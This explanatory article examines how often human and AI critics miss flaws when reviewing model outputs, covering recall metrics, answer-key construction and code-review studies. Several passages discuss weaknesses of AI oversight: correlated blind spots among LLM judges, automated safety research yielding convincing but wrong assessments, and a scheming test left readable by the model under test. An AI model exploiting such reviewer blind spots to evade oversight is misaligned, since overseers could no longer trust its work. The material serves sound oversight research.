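# What human and AI critics miss when they review model outputs

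## What a critic does and what counts as a miss

People, other language models or both often check a language model's output, such as a program, an answer or a research report, before anyone relies on it. A critic is a person or model that reads an output and describes what is wrong with it, and a critique is the critic's written list of alleged flaws. A flaw is anything in the output, or missing from it, that makes it wrong, unsafe or unfit for its purpose. Programmers call a flaw in code a defect or a bug. Human and AI critics both miss flaws, and anyone who sets up a review needs to know roughly how many they miss and what kinds.

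OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes an example in which ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". The function checks whether the file's absolute path begins with "/safedir" and, if it doesn't, raises an error named FileAccessError. But the path "/safedir_private/passwords.txt" also begins with "/safedir", so the function lets through files from a neighbouring directory. Python also has no built-in error named FileAccessError, and the code printed in the paper doesn't define one, so refusing a file would produce an error about an undefined name instead of the intended message. The critique by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques, identifies the first flaw and suggests a more reliable comparison, but doesn't mention the second flaw.

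A reviewer who reads the critique will presumably send the function back, and rightly. But if the author fixes only the problems listed in the critique, the next version will still contain the undefined error, even though the function has been reviewed.

### Where people use critiques

Critiques help produce training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly, so it can reward flaws that the raters miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) re-examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the LLM critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without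 critiques, second raters lowered the rating as much for 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group.

Critics also check the work of coding agents, which are models that program largely on their own. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that can be reviewed before it is merged. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated reviewer reads every pull request at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Many pull requests elsewhere get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and found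 no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones. One likely reason is that people don't have enough time to review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a case study of a company with an AI productivity mandate, concludes that human attention and judgement have become the bottleneck.

The most ambitious use is scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise models whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Here the critique is meant to help a person judge the answer, whether or not anyone then improves it. The stakes are highest when the output is itself evidence about safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents doing safety research could produce a convincing but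 wrong assessment of the next model, even if no agent intends sabotage, because reviewers repeatedly overlook the same errors.

### Counting what a critic finds

A critic's recall is the share of an output's flaws that the critic finds. Precision is the share of the flaws a critic reports that are real, and a reported flaw that is not real is a false alarm. When several critics read the same output, coverage is the share of its flaws that at least one of them finds. Residual flaws are those still in the output after the whole review. The table applies these definitions to an invented output with ten flaws.

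| | Critic A | Critic B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alleged flaws | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Real flaws found | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Share of flaws found | 60% (recall) | 40% (recall) | 70% (coverage) |
| Precision | 75% | 80% | 70% |

Critic B adds only one flaw to A's six, because A already found three of B's four. The false alarms do not overlap, so anyone who reads the combined list has to deal with all three.

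These ratios are only as accurate as the list of flaws used to calculate them. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to search 20 software projects and scored their findings against 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed over the following 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of these bugs, and at most 8.1% of any run's findings matched the list. The unmatched findings would count as false alarms, but a panel of LLM judges, which agreed well with a human grader, confirmed 84% of a sample of them as real bugs that were missing from the list.

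Counting flaws also requires a rule for when two descriptions refer to the same flaw. *PROBE* treats them as the same if fixing the root cause of either would also fix the other. This rule changes the score in the "/safedir" example. CriticGPT's comment also mentions symbolic links, which are directory entries that point elsewhere on the disk, and the comparison it suggests would not stop them. The path check therefore arguably contains two flaws, which means the critique found two out of three. A looser rule that counted those two as one would give a score of one out of two.

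Critics can buy recall with false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that the longer a critique was, the likelier it was to include the known bug, and also the likelier to contain invented problems and nitpicks, which is why they had raters score these things separately. How much noise is worth tolerating depends on what it costs. Trębacz and colleagues weigh a finding by its expected benefit. If $p$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ what a correct finding saves, $V$ the cost of verifying it and $F$ the damage from a false alarm, the finding is worth showing when

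$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose that checking a reported bug takes ten minutes, and that the lost patience from a false alarm is as bad as losing another ten. A bug that would waste an hour is then worth reporting if the critic is at least 29% confident that it is real, and one that would waste ten hours is worth reporting at a little over 3%. For the reviewer that OpenAI's engineers use, the team accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms because they reasoned that people bypass a noisy tool. For the automated checks used while training code-writing models, they favored recall over fewer false alarms, since no engineer has to read those alarms.

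### Naming the flaw and rejecting the output

A critic can fail by not naming a particular flaw or by accepting an output that should have been rejected. Either failure can occur without the other more easily than one might expect.

A critic's recall can be a poor guide to how many bad outputs it catches. If each output has five serious flaws and a critic has a 30% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its recall is only 30%. But it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one flaw in an output, so most of the bad outputs are rejected. If each output instead has nine trivial slips and one dangerous error, a critic that finds every slip but always misses the error has 90% recall. When slips aren't grounds for rejection, all of those outputs are accepted.

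Real critics show the gap too. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a system in which one model reads code that another wrote and grades each finding as blocking or merely advisory. The test set held 110 defective programs, all of which had passed the tests visible to the auditor, and 150 correct ones. Over eight readings, an auditor from the same vendor as the code's author raised some finding on 59.1% of the defective programs but blocked only about 4% of them. It blocked 3.3% of the correct programs, so its verdicts barely told the two groups apart. An auditor from a different vendor raised findings on fewer defective programs, 34.5%, and blocked 30.0%, at the price of blocking 16.0% of the correct ones. Which auditor is better depends entirely on whether one counts findings or verdicts. (The auditors also differed in their sampling settings, and a finding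 on a defective program need not concern its actual defect, so 59.1% is an upper limit on what the first auditor had really seen.)

Some evaluations score only the verdict. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, a run fails if the final approved output contains at least one critical defect, and a refusal to approve because of a design flaw counts as a success. This suits a journal or a safety team, whose main concern is what gets published or released. But a reviewer who approved nothing would never let a defect through, so the score means little unless it is reported with the share of sound outputs the reviewer refused.

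### Random and systematic misses

A random miss is a flaw that a critic overlooks but would have caught on another reading. It can happen because a person's attention wanders or because a language model picks its words partly by chance. A second review has a fair chance of catching the flaw. A systematic miss recurs on every reading because the critic lacks some knowledge or context, or because its instructions don't tell it to look for the flaw, so repeating the same review doesn't help.

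Dong's figures allow a rough separation of the two. In one reading, the auditor from the other vendor blocked 10.7% of the defective programs. If every program had the same 10.7% chance of being blocked at each reading, eight readings would have blocked 1 − 0.893⁸, or about 60%. They blocked 30.0%. Rereading nearly tripled the catch, but some programs were far easier for this auditor to catch than others, and it had almost no chance of catching many of the rest. Twenty readings by models of three families still failed to block 57 of the 110 defective programs.

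Some of the 57 misses may not count as misses in any useful sense. Two model raters later judged that in 44 of them, the written specification never settled what the program should do in the case that the hidden tests checked. A critic couldn't have worked this out by reading more carefully, because it hadn't been given the information it needed. Adding three more model families, for forty readings in all, reduced the number that no critic caught to 32, so some of the misses that looked systematic were specific to the first three families.

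Different models share many blind spots, though. Paina and colleagues ran one model nine times on the same projects and compared its finds with those of other models. Another model caught a bug 87% of the time if all nine runs had caught it, but only 5% of the time if all nine had missed it. The second figure would be expected to be 12–17% if the models' finds overlapped only in the types of bug they favour. Repeated runs of a single model still differ enough to be worth merging, and both *PROBE* and *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of LLM code reviews, report higher recall from doing so.

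The same pattern appears in verdicts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied LLM judges that choose the better of two answers, and expressed the value of a panel as the number of fully independent judges that would carry the same statistical information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. This problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. Approval from three strong models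 is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent approvals would be.

### Code review as the human comparison

The best evidence on human critics comes from code review, in which programmers read each other's changes. Code review has a long record, and defects in code are unusually easy to check. A failing test or a later repair can show that a reviewer missed a flaw, which is much harder to establish for an essay. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection, traces the formal practice to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan at IBM. Fagan prescribed stages from planning and individual preparation to rework and follow-up.

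One weakness of the comparison is that code reviewers are only partly looking for defects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Another 39% gave improving the code, such as its readability and consistency, and others named spreading knowledge or keeping the team informed. Of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified, 14% concerned defects and 29% concerned code improvements. A small number of defect comments is therefore poor evidence of low recall, since nobody knows how many defects the code contained or how hard the reviewer was looking for them. Studies that ask reviewers to find known defects avoid this problem, but they are less realistic.

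Reviewers of code also tend to know the author. At Microsoft, the author picked the reviewers, and in 20–40% of cases reviewers talked to the author in person to understand the change. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, reports that familiarity affects whether people accept an invitation to review. Duma and colleagues classified 28% of the human comments on agents' pull requests as commands to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people.

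A model's mistakes may also differ from those a human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that stores a test for scheming (covert pursuit of a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", whose name the model under test can read. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it. Training on human approval makes review harder because it leaves behind the errors that people tend not to notice. OpenAI may have found a similar pattern. Its automated reviewer recovered known issues more often in human-written code than in code from its sister model, though the test covered only issues that people had already identified.

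Much of what models now produce is not code. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not, and many judgements in research are fuzzy. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared two machine-learning research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and the order of presentation affected their choice. A real proposal can have several weaknesses that interact, and the critic has no version without the flaws to compare it with. In the log of an agent's long task, a mistake may be spread over many steps, none of them wrong by itself. OpenAI said its work on CriticGPT had not addressed long tasks or dispersed errors.

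## Building a test set to measure recall

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in everyday work, so nobody can calculate a critic's recall on it. Measuring recall takes outputs whose flaws are already known. The list of those flaws is the answer key, and a test with it goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect outputs of the kind the critic will review, preferably too recent for an AI critic to have met them in training.
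2. Establish the flaws in each output, and write down where each one is and why it is wrong.
3. Mix in clean controls, which are outputs believed to be flawless, without telling the critic which ones they are.
4. Run the critic with the instructions, files and time it would have in a real review.
5. Match its critiques to the key under a rule fixed beforehand.
6. Report the share of known flaws it found, with an interval for the uncertainty, and the share of clean controls on which it raised an alarm.

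Most of the difficulty in building the test set is establishing which flaws the outputs contain. Testers get these flaws from four sources, and each source can distort the measured recall in a different way.

### Four sources of known flaws

The quickest method is to deliberately insert flaws into outputs that seem correct. A person can do this, as the contractors hired by McAleese and colleagues did for CriticGPT. A language model can also do it, as can a simple program that swaps one operator for another. The tester then knows what is wrong and where, provided the insertion worked. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used one model to plant errors in scientific papers and another to filter out failed insertions. They checked 40 of the remaining errors by hand and found that 33 were genuine, 2 weren't errors and 5 were debatable.

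Natural flaws that a person has already caught are easy to collect, since software projects keep their review comments. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, built an answer key from the human comments on 350 merged pull requests. The main weakness of such a key is that it omits any flaw the reviewers didn't mention. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, took 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests, then had 80 engineers check 2,145 comments that six models had written on the same code. This added 1,114 issues, almost three times as many as the human reviews had supplied.

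Escaped defects are bugs that passed review and surfaced later. They are natural too, and somebody thought them worth fixing, but the tester has to work out which change caused each one. The usual method, called SZZ after its three inventors, takes the lines that a bug fix removed or altered and looks up the change that last touched them. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, tested six versions of it on the Linux kernel, where developers record which earlier change caused a bug. Across 76,046 such records, precision and recall both lay between 0.40 and 0.60. When SZZ blames the wrong change, the critic loses a point for not finding a bug that the change doesn't contain.

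More than one in six of the Linux fixes only added lines, which leaves SZZ nothing to look up. Such fixes often supply something the author forgot, such as a check for bad input, so an answer key built this way probably contains too few omissions. Filtering can skew the key further. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) kept only defects that led back to a single pull request and that a model considered preventable by careful review. They acknowledge that the model may have thrown out defects a human could catch.

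The remaining source is expert annotation, in which specialists read an output and mark what is wrong with it. It is slow and expensive, and the specialists don't always agree.

### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what expert annotation involves, with five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar.

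In the CELS dataset, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each argued both sides of 113 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. At least two specialists read every sentence and explained anything they found illogical, untrue or misleading. One of the Lojban reviewers had chaired the committee that defines the language. A sentence counted as flawed if both reviewers objected to it (for law, at least two of three) and as correct if nobody did. The researchers labelled sentences with a single objection ambiguous and left them out of the scoring.

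Both doctors objected to 598 of the surgery sentences, and only one objected to another 479. So when at least one doctor objected to a sentence, both did little more than half the time. Leaving out the disputed sentences makes the key more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the subtler flaws, which would make critics' recall look better than it is.

The medical-exam dataset also uses natural errors. The researchers chose its 319 questions so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them wrongly. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed GPT-4's reasoning without seeing the official answer. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers excluded from their results the 97 questions on which neither clinician reached the official answer.

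Before the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. The clinician who worked on every question agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it. The agreement rate among the doctors who took turns as second clinician didn't change. This is thin evidence, but it is a reason not to tell critics what share of a test set is flawed.

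The other three datasets combine inserted errors with human annotation. GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions to mathematics and science problems and put bugs into working programs, and people checked the results. For one set of very hard science questions, experts, most with doctorates, revised 165 of the 198 drafts. The experts were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. Two programmers judged each program, and a computer science lecturer settled the 32 disputed cases.

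### Keys that fix a score in advance

If the answer key consists of the issues that human reviewers raised, those reviewers have 100% recall by construction, however much they overlooked, and an AI critic can at best match them. Kumar found that eight models detected 15–31% of the issues that people had raised, and concluded that AI review remains far below human expert performance. The figures don't support this conclusion, because Kumar didn't measure any human against the same key. A second human reviewer might also have missed many of the issues that the first reviewers raised.

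Human reviews account for only 391 of the 1,505 issues (26%) in Zhang and colleagues' enlarged key. GPT-5.2 found 47% when given only the change and its description. But this comparison is biased in the opposite direction, toward GPT-5.2, because it was one of the six models whose comments went into the key.

If a test set consists of defects that escaped review, the original reviewers' recall on it is zero, except for any defects they flagged and the author ignored. An AI critic that finds a tenth of these defects will look better than those reviewers, even if it would have missed everything they caught. Choosing flaws because a model missed them similarly biases the test against that model. Every flawed program in FindTheFlaws is one that GPT-4 had failed to recognise as flawed, so these programs would make a poor test of GPT-4.

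| Source of the key | Recall of the original human reviewers | Flaws the key tends to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted flaws | Not fixed | Mistakes nobody thought to insert |
| Flaws a person caught | 100% | Whatever the reviewers overlooked |
| Escaped defects | 0% | Whatever the reviewers caught, and defects not yet discovered |
| Expert annotation | Not fixed | Flaws that experts dispute or miss |

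A fair comparison needs an answer key that neither the people nor the models produced, and both groups must review the same outputs independently. Having people grade a model's comments is not enough. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), annotators judged 150 comments by review bots, and 61% of the comments identified real issues. The paper points out that this can't estimate human recall, because the annotators never reviewed the code independently.

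### Why inserted flaws may be easier to see

Human and AI critics have no fixed score on inserted flaws, but such flaws can make every critic look better than it is. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested twelve models on 42 hardware designs. Each design came with a correct module, a module containing a real error by a code-writing model, and a module with one small artificial change, such as a swapped operator. The models accepted 28 of 504 modules with real errors but only 9 of 504 with artificial ones. The artificial errors thus understated the share of bad modules accepted about threefold, even though the rejection rates were close (94% for real errors and 98% for artificial ones). Mahmud suggests that an artificial change shows up as a single odd token, whereas a model's own error sits in code generated to look right.

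A language model asked to insert a plausible mistake will tend to produce the kinds it can recognise, and a critic with similar training will probably recognise them too. The answer key therefore omits mistakes that neither model can produce or recognise. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their planted errors may lean towards those that models notice, which would make their recall figures too high. Recall also depends on which model inserts the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 errors planted in scientific papers, critics identified Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors more often than GPT-5's.

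An inserted flaw also tends to be inconsistent with the rest of the output, because the author wrote the rest to fit the correct version. When an author has misunderstood something, the whole output may be consistent with the mistake.

Inserted flaws aren't always easier to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble with the bugs their contractors inserted than with natural bugs. This isn't surprising, since the contractors were trying to be subtle and a rater had already caught each of the natural bugs. It is safest to use both kinds and report recall on each separately.

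### Clean controls

Including correct outputs in the test set reveals whether a critic rejects too much. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8%. Without the correct modules, GPT-4.1 would have looked like the better reviewer, because it accepted only 1.8% of the buggy modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5%.

Controls are also the cleanest way to count false alarms. In a flawed output, a reported flaw that matches none of the known ones may well be real, as most were in *PROBE*. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports no precision for its review agents for this reason.

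A control should resemble the flawed outputs in subject, length and origin, or the critic may learn to tell them apart by an irrelevant difference. Mahmud paired every buggy module with a correct one written to the same specification, showed the critic one module at a time, and removed file names and comments that gave away the answer.

The labels can be wrong. In 6 of Mahmud's original 120 pairs, the "buggy" module was equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of a quirk in the simulation. Those six pairs produced half of all the apparent misses, and he removed them from the main results. All twelve models failed on another module because its specification didn't match the reference solution. A label is worth rechecking when several critics give the same answer and it contradicts the label.

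### Matching critiques to flaws

Most rules for matching a critique to the key require it to point to the same place and name the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues first check that the passage the critic quotes contains the altered text. An LLM judge then rates how well the critic's explanation fits the planted error on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a find. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of the instruction files that people write for coding agents, uses a stricter rule. A human judge must copy out a passage from the AI review that raises the same concern in the same direction. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) relies less on wording because it ties each human review to an executable test and reports how often the automated tools pass.

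Pointing to the right place is too lenient a criterion for counting an error as found, and so is a correct verdict on whether the output is flawed. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of Mahmud's buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them. Recchia and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o was close to the best models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but well behind them at identifying the error.

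Measured recall also depends on the judge and its prompt. Pereira and colleagues had three LLM judges score the same set of GPT-5.2 review comments, each with a balanced, a strict and a lenient prompt. The judges credited GPT-5.2 with finding between 22% and 31% of the known defects. The lenient prompt didn't always produce the highest score. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, recall was 31% under the balanced prompt, 25% under the strict one and 24% under the lenient one. Two recall figures are therefore hard to compare unless the same judge, with the same prompt, produced both.

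People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, particularly when the judge and the critic come from the same model family. Mahmud used two LLM judges from different companies, and both rated explanations from their own model family more favorably, one of them by up to 9 points.

It also helps to measure how a critic scores when it already knows the answer. Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and flawed solutions to their science questions, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. It named the same first error as the experts in only 74% of cases. A critic that scores 70% against that answer key has little room to improve, and much of its shortfall may come from the key or from how answers are matched to it.

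### Uncertainty and small groups

Suppose a critic finds 26 of 40 inserted flaws. Its measured recall is 65%, but a different 40 flaws of the same sort would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured recall (0.65), $n$ is the number of flaws (40), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.637 ± 0.142, or about 50% to 78%. The test can't distinguish a critic that finds half of all such flaws from one that finds three-quarters. (Mahmud uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which is a little wider, at about 48% to 79% for this example.)

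Testers usually want to know which kinds of flaw a critic misses, but small test sets are very poor at showing this. The table splits the same 40 flaws evenly among five hypothetical kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Found | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 8 of 8 | 100% | 68–100% |
| Unhandled input | 6 of 8 | 75% | 41–93% |
| Misused library | 5 of 8 | 63% | 31–86% |
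| Security hole | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22–78% |
| Missing requirement | 3 of 8 | 38% | 14–69% |

This test is too small to show that the critic is perfect at calculations and poor at missing requirements. Even those two intervals just overlap. Fisher's exact test on these two kinds of flaw alone gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would normally count as significant. But five kinds make ten possible pairs, and a tester who picks the most extreme pair after seeing the results will often find a gap this large by luck. Pereira and colleagues draw no conclusions from groups of fewer than ten defects. Estimating a recall of around 65% to within 10 points either way takes about 85 flaws, so five kinds would need about 425.

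The Wilson formula also assumes that flaws are independent. If the 40 flaws come from ten outputs, four in each, a critic that misunderstands one output may miss all four of its flaws. With a correlation of 0.2 between flaws in the same output, the 40 carry as much information as 25 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 45–81%. Nguyen and colleagues account for this by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw whole papers at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculate recall each time.

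These intervals account only for chance in which flaws ended up in the test. In Nguyen and colleagues' hand-checked sample, 7 of the 40 planted errors were invalid or debatable. If the same were true of the 40 flaws in this example, and the critic had rightly ignored all seven, its recall on the real flaws would be 26 out of 33, or 79%, which is above the top of the original interval.

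## Choosing human reviewers: detection rates and expertise

People have tried to measure how much human reviewers find since at least 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* defined the "error detection efficiency" of an inspection. This is the inspection team's recall, and a team normally had about four people.

### The share of flaws that people find

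Fagan's most detailed case is a COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna. Three to five people inspected the design and later the code. The two inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, testing found another 8, and six months of use revealed none, so the inspections found 82% of the known errors. In a systems-programming project at IBM, the two inspections together found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

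The denominator of a detection rate includes only the errors that somebody eventually noticed. If another 10 errors per thousand statements had stayed hidden in the Aetna program, the true rate would have been 68%. Fagan also warned that the results depended on many factors and couldn't be considered representative. Later summaries tend to be less careful. IfSQ's *Code Inspection Powers Up Testing Strategies*, a web page on software quality, states that design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70% of a product's defects, but doesn't explain how anyone counted the remaining defects. Errors seem harder to find in programs that are already reliable, presumably because the ones that survive careful development are hard to see. In an experiment with such programs, people found more errors by inspection than by two other methods, but none of the three methods found more than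 half of the known errors.

In 308 inspections by industrial engineers over three years, individuals found about 53% of the faults on average, and teams of two found about 76%. The number of faults found per unit of time varied tenfold between engineers, but a slow reviewer who works longer may find as large a share of the faults as a fast one.

The same inspections tested checklists, which Fagan had recommended because he believed that people must be taught or prompted to find errors. His lists included questions such as whether each branch in the code leads to the right place. The 308 inspections gave no evidence that checklists significantly improved results. Checklists may still help, since such large differences between people could easily hide a modest benefit, and other research on inspection checklists has reported positive results. But the result does suggest that a checklist won't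 make up for a poor choice of reviewer.

A smaller study had an answer key from the start. Thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types:

- cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser
- cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request
- SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command

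None of the thirty developers found all seven vulnerabilities, which fits well with the average from the 308 inspections. If each developer had a 53% chance of finding each vulnerability, independently of the others, the chance of finding all seven would be only 1.2%, and there would be a 70% chance that nobody in a group of thirty did so. With 80% recall, the chance that nobody found all seven would be below 0.1%, so the result makes very high recall unlikely.

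The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Ranking reviewers only by the real flaws they find may therefore favor people who flag indiscriminately.

Another way to find faults in code is to run the program and see what breaks. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students apply code reading and two kinds of testing to small programs. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* cites this paper and a later one for the finding that code reading detected about 80% more faults per hour than testing. That is a good argument for reading code, but the rate doesn't show how many faults the readers missed.

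### Differences between reviewers

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied why some inspections find more defects than others in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*. They used data from 88 code inspections at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a new compiler for telephone-switching software. In an earlier experiment on the same inspections, the team had varied the number of reviewers, the number of sessions and whether the author repaired defects between sessions. None of these significantly affected the number of defects found. The team had drawn the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of eleven, so a reviewer's results shouldn't depend on having been given unusually buggy code.

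The table converts the figures in their analysis of variance into approximate shares of the total variation in the number of defects found.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Size of the code | 16% |
| Part of the compiler it belonged to | 12% |
| Whether two particular reviewers took part | 18% |
| Team size, sessions and repairs between sessions | 2% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

Most parts of the compiler had only one author, so the effect of the part can't be separated from the effect of the author. The outcome is the number of defects found, not the share of those present, so the first two rows may only mean that some code had more defects to find. The reviewers' row is harder to dismiss. Picking two reviewers out of eleven after seeing the data makes a chance finding more likely, but both p-values were below 0.001 and would stay below 0.01 if multiplied by eleven to correct for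 this.

All eleven reviewers had been with the organisation for at least five years, had similar development backgrounds and had received inspection training, so a manager who required five years' service and inspection training would have accepted all of them. Because Porter and colleagues had no usable measure of experience, they couldn't test whether it explained the remaining differences.

The number of issues a reviewer raised would not have been a good guide either. Two reviewers raised many issues, but the review meeting dropped most of them. Two others also raised many, but most concerned maintenance, such as missing comments or breaches of coding standards, which are useful to report but aren't defects. Members of the compiler team raised more issues on average than reviewers from other projects, and a very high share of those were also about maintenance.

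Porter and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how good reviewers read code rather than rearrange the steps of an inspection. A column in Communications of the ACM also cites several studies against the idea that formal inspections, with assigned roles and prior training, are the most effective kind.

### Evidence from escaped defects

Researchers can study far more reviews by using the records of large software projects, but these records show only the defects that escaped review, not how many the reviewers caught.

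McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied three open-source systems: Qt, an application framework, and VTK and ITK, toolkits for graphics and image analysis. For each component, or directory of code, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. Components in which people had reviewed a larger share of the changes tended to have fewer defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. Among components in which every change had been reviewed, those with a larger share of changes approved without discussion tended to have more defects in all three releases that had enough data.

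The researchers estimate that little reviewing can add as many as two defects to a component, and little participation as many as five. These numbers are less certain than they look because the researchers rounded every fractional prediction up, so a component with a predicted 0.1 defects counts as having one.

The Qt results are also oddly unstable. The paper's counts imply that in Qt 5.0, 18% of fully reviewed components had a defect after release, compared with 23% of the others. The gap was much larger in Qt 5.1, at 11% compared with 35%. Yet in models that controlled for other factors, such as earlier defects and the number of occasional authors, reviewing had a significant effect in 5.0 but not in 5.1.

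In *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Qt data from a later version of this work and applied the same methods to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. The review measures that mattered varied with the release and with the other variables in the model. Leaving out all the review measures reduced the share of variation that the models explained by at most two percentage points. A component's earlier defects and its number of authors were generally much better predictors. When they discussed the results with McIntosh, he said he didn't expect review measures to predict defects better than these traditional measures.

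Krutauz and colleagues then used Bayesian networks, which map how all the variables depend on one another, and found no direct link between review measures and later defects. Changes without discussion, for instance, tended to occur in files that had already had many defects, and such files tend to have more defects later. This may partly explain the earlier finding about undiscussed changes.

These studies can't establish how many defects a given amount of extra reviewing prevents, but they don't show that review is useless either. A team may send its most careful reviewers to its most dangerous code, which would make good reviewing look harmful. A component's later defects also depend on how many its developers introduced, which nobody observed.

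The most alarming figure of this sort comes from *Investigating Code Review Quality*, in which Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues report that 54% of reviewed changes at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, introduced bugs. They studied changes that entered Mozilla's main code repository in 2013 and counted 15,188 of 28,127 reviews as having missed a bug. They inferred these misses from the bug tracker and code history, without inspecting the changes themselves. They treated every change linked to an entry in the bug tracker as a bug fix, then used the SZZ algorithm to find the earlier changes that had last touched the repaired lines. They discarded any earlier changes that postdated the bug report and counted the reviews that had approved the rest as misses.

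Treating every linked change as a bug fix can overcount bugs, because Mozilla's tracker also holds feature requests, which the researchers couldn't separate from real bugs. If a developer rewrites a correct line to add a feature, the change that introduced the line can end up among the suspects. The researchers checked the results for 100 changes by hand and found that 39 of the 429 suspects (9%) had only altered comments, blank lines or formatting. SZZ can also flag changes that didn't introduce a bug and miss ones that did, as Lyu and colleagues found on the Linux kernel. The count also leaves out bugs that nobody had fixed by mid-2014. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 54%.

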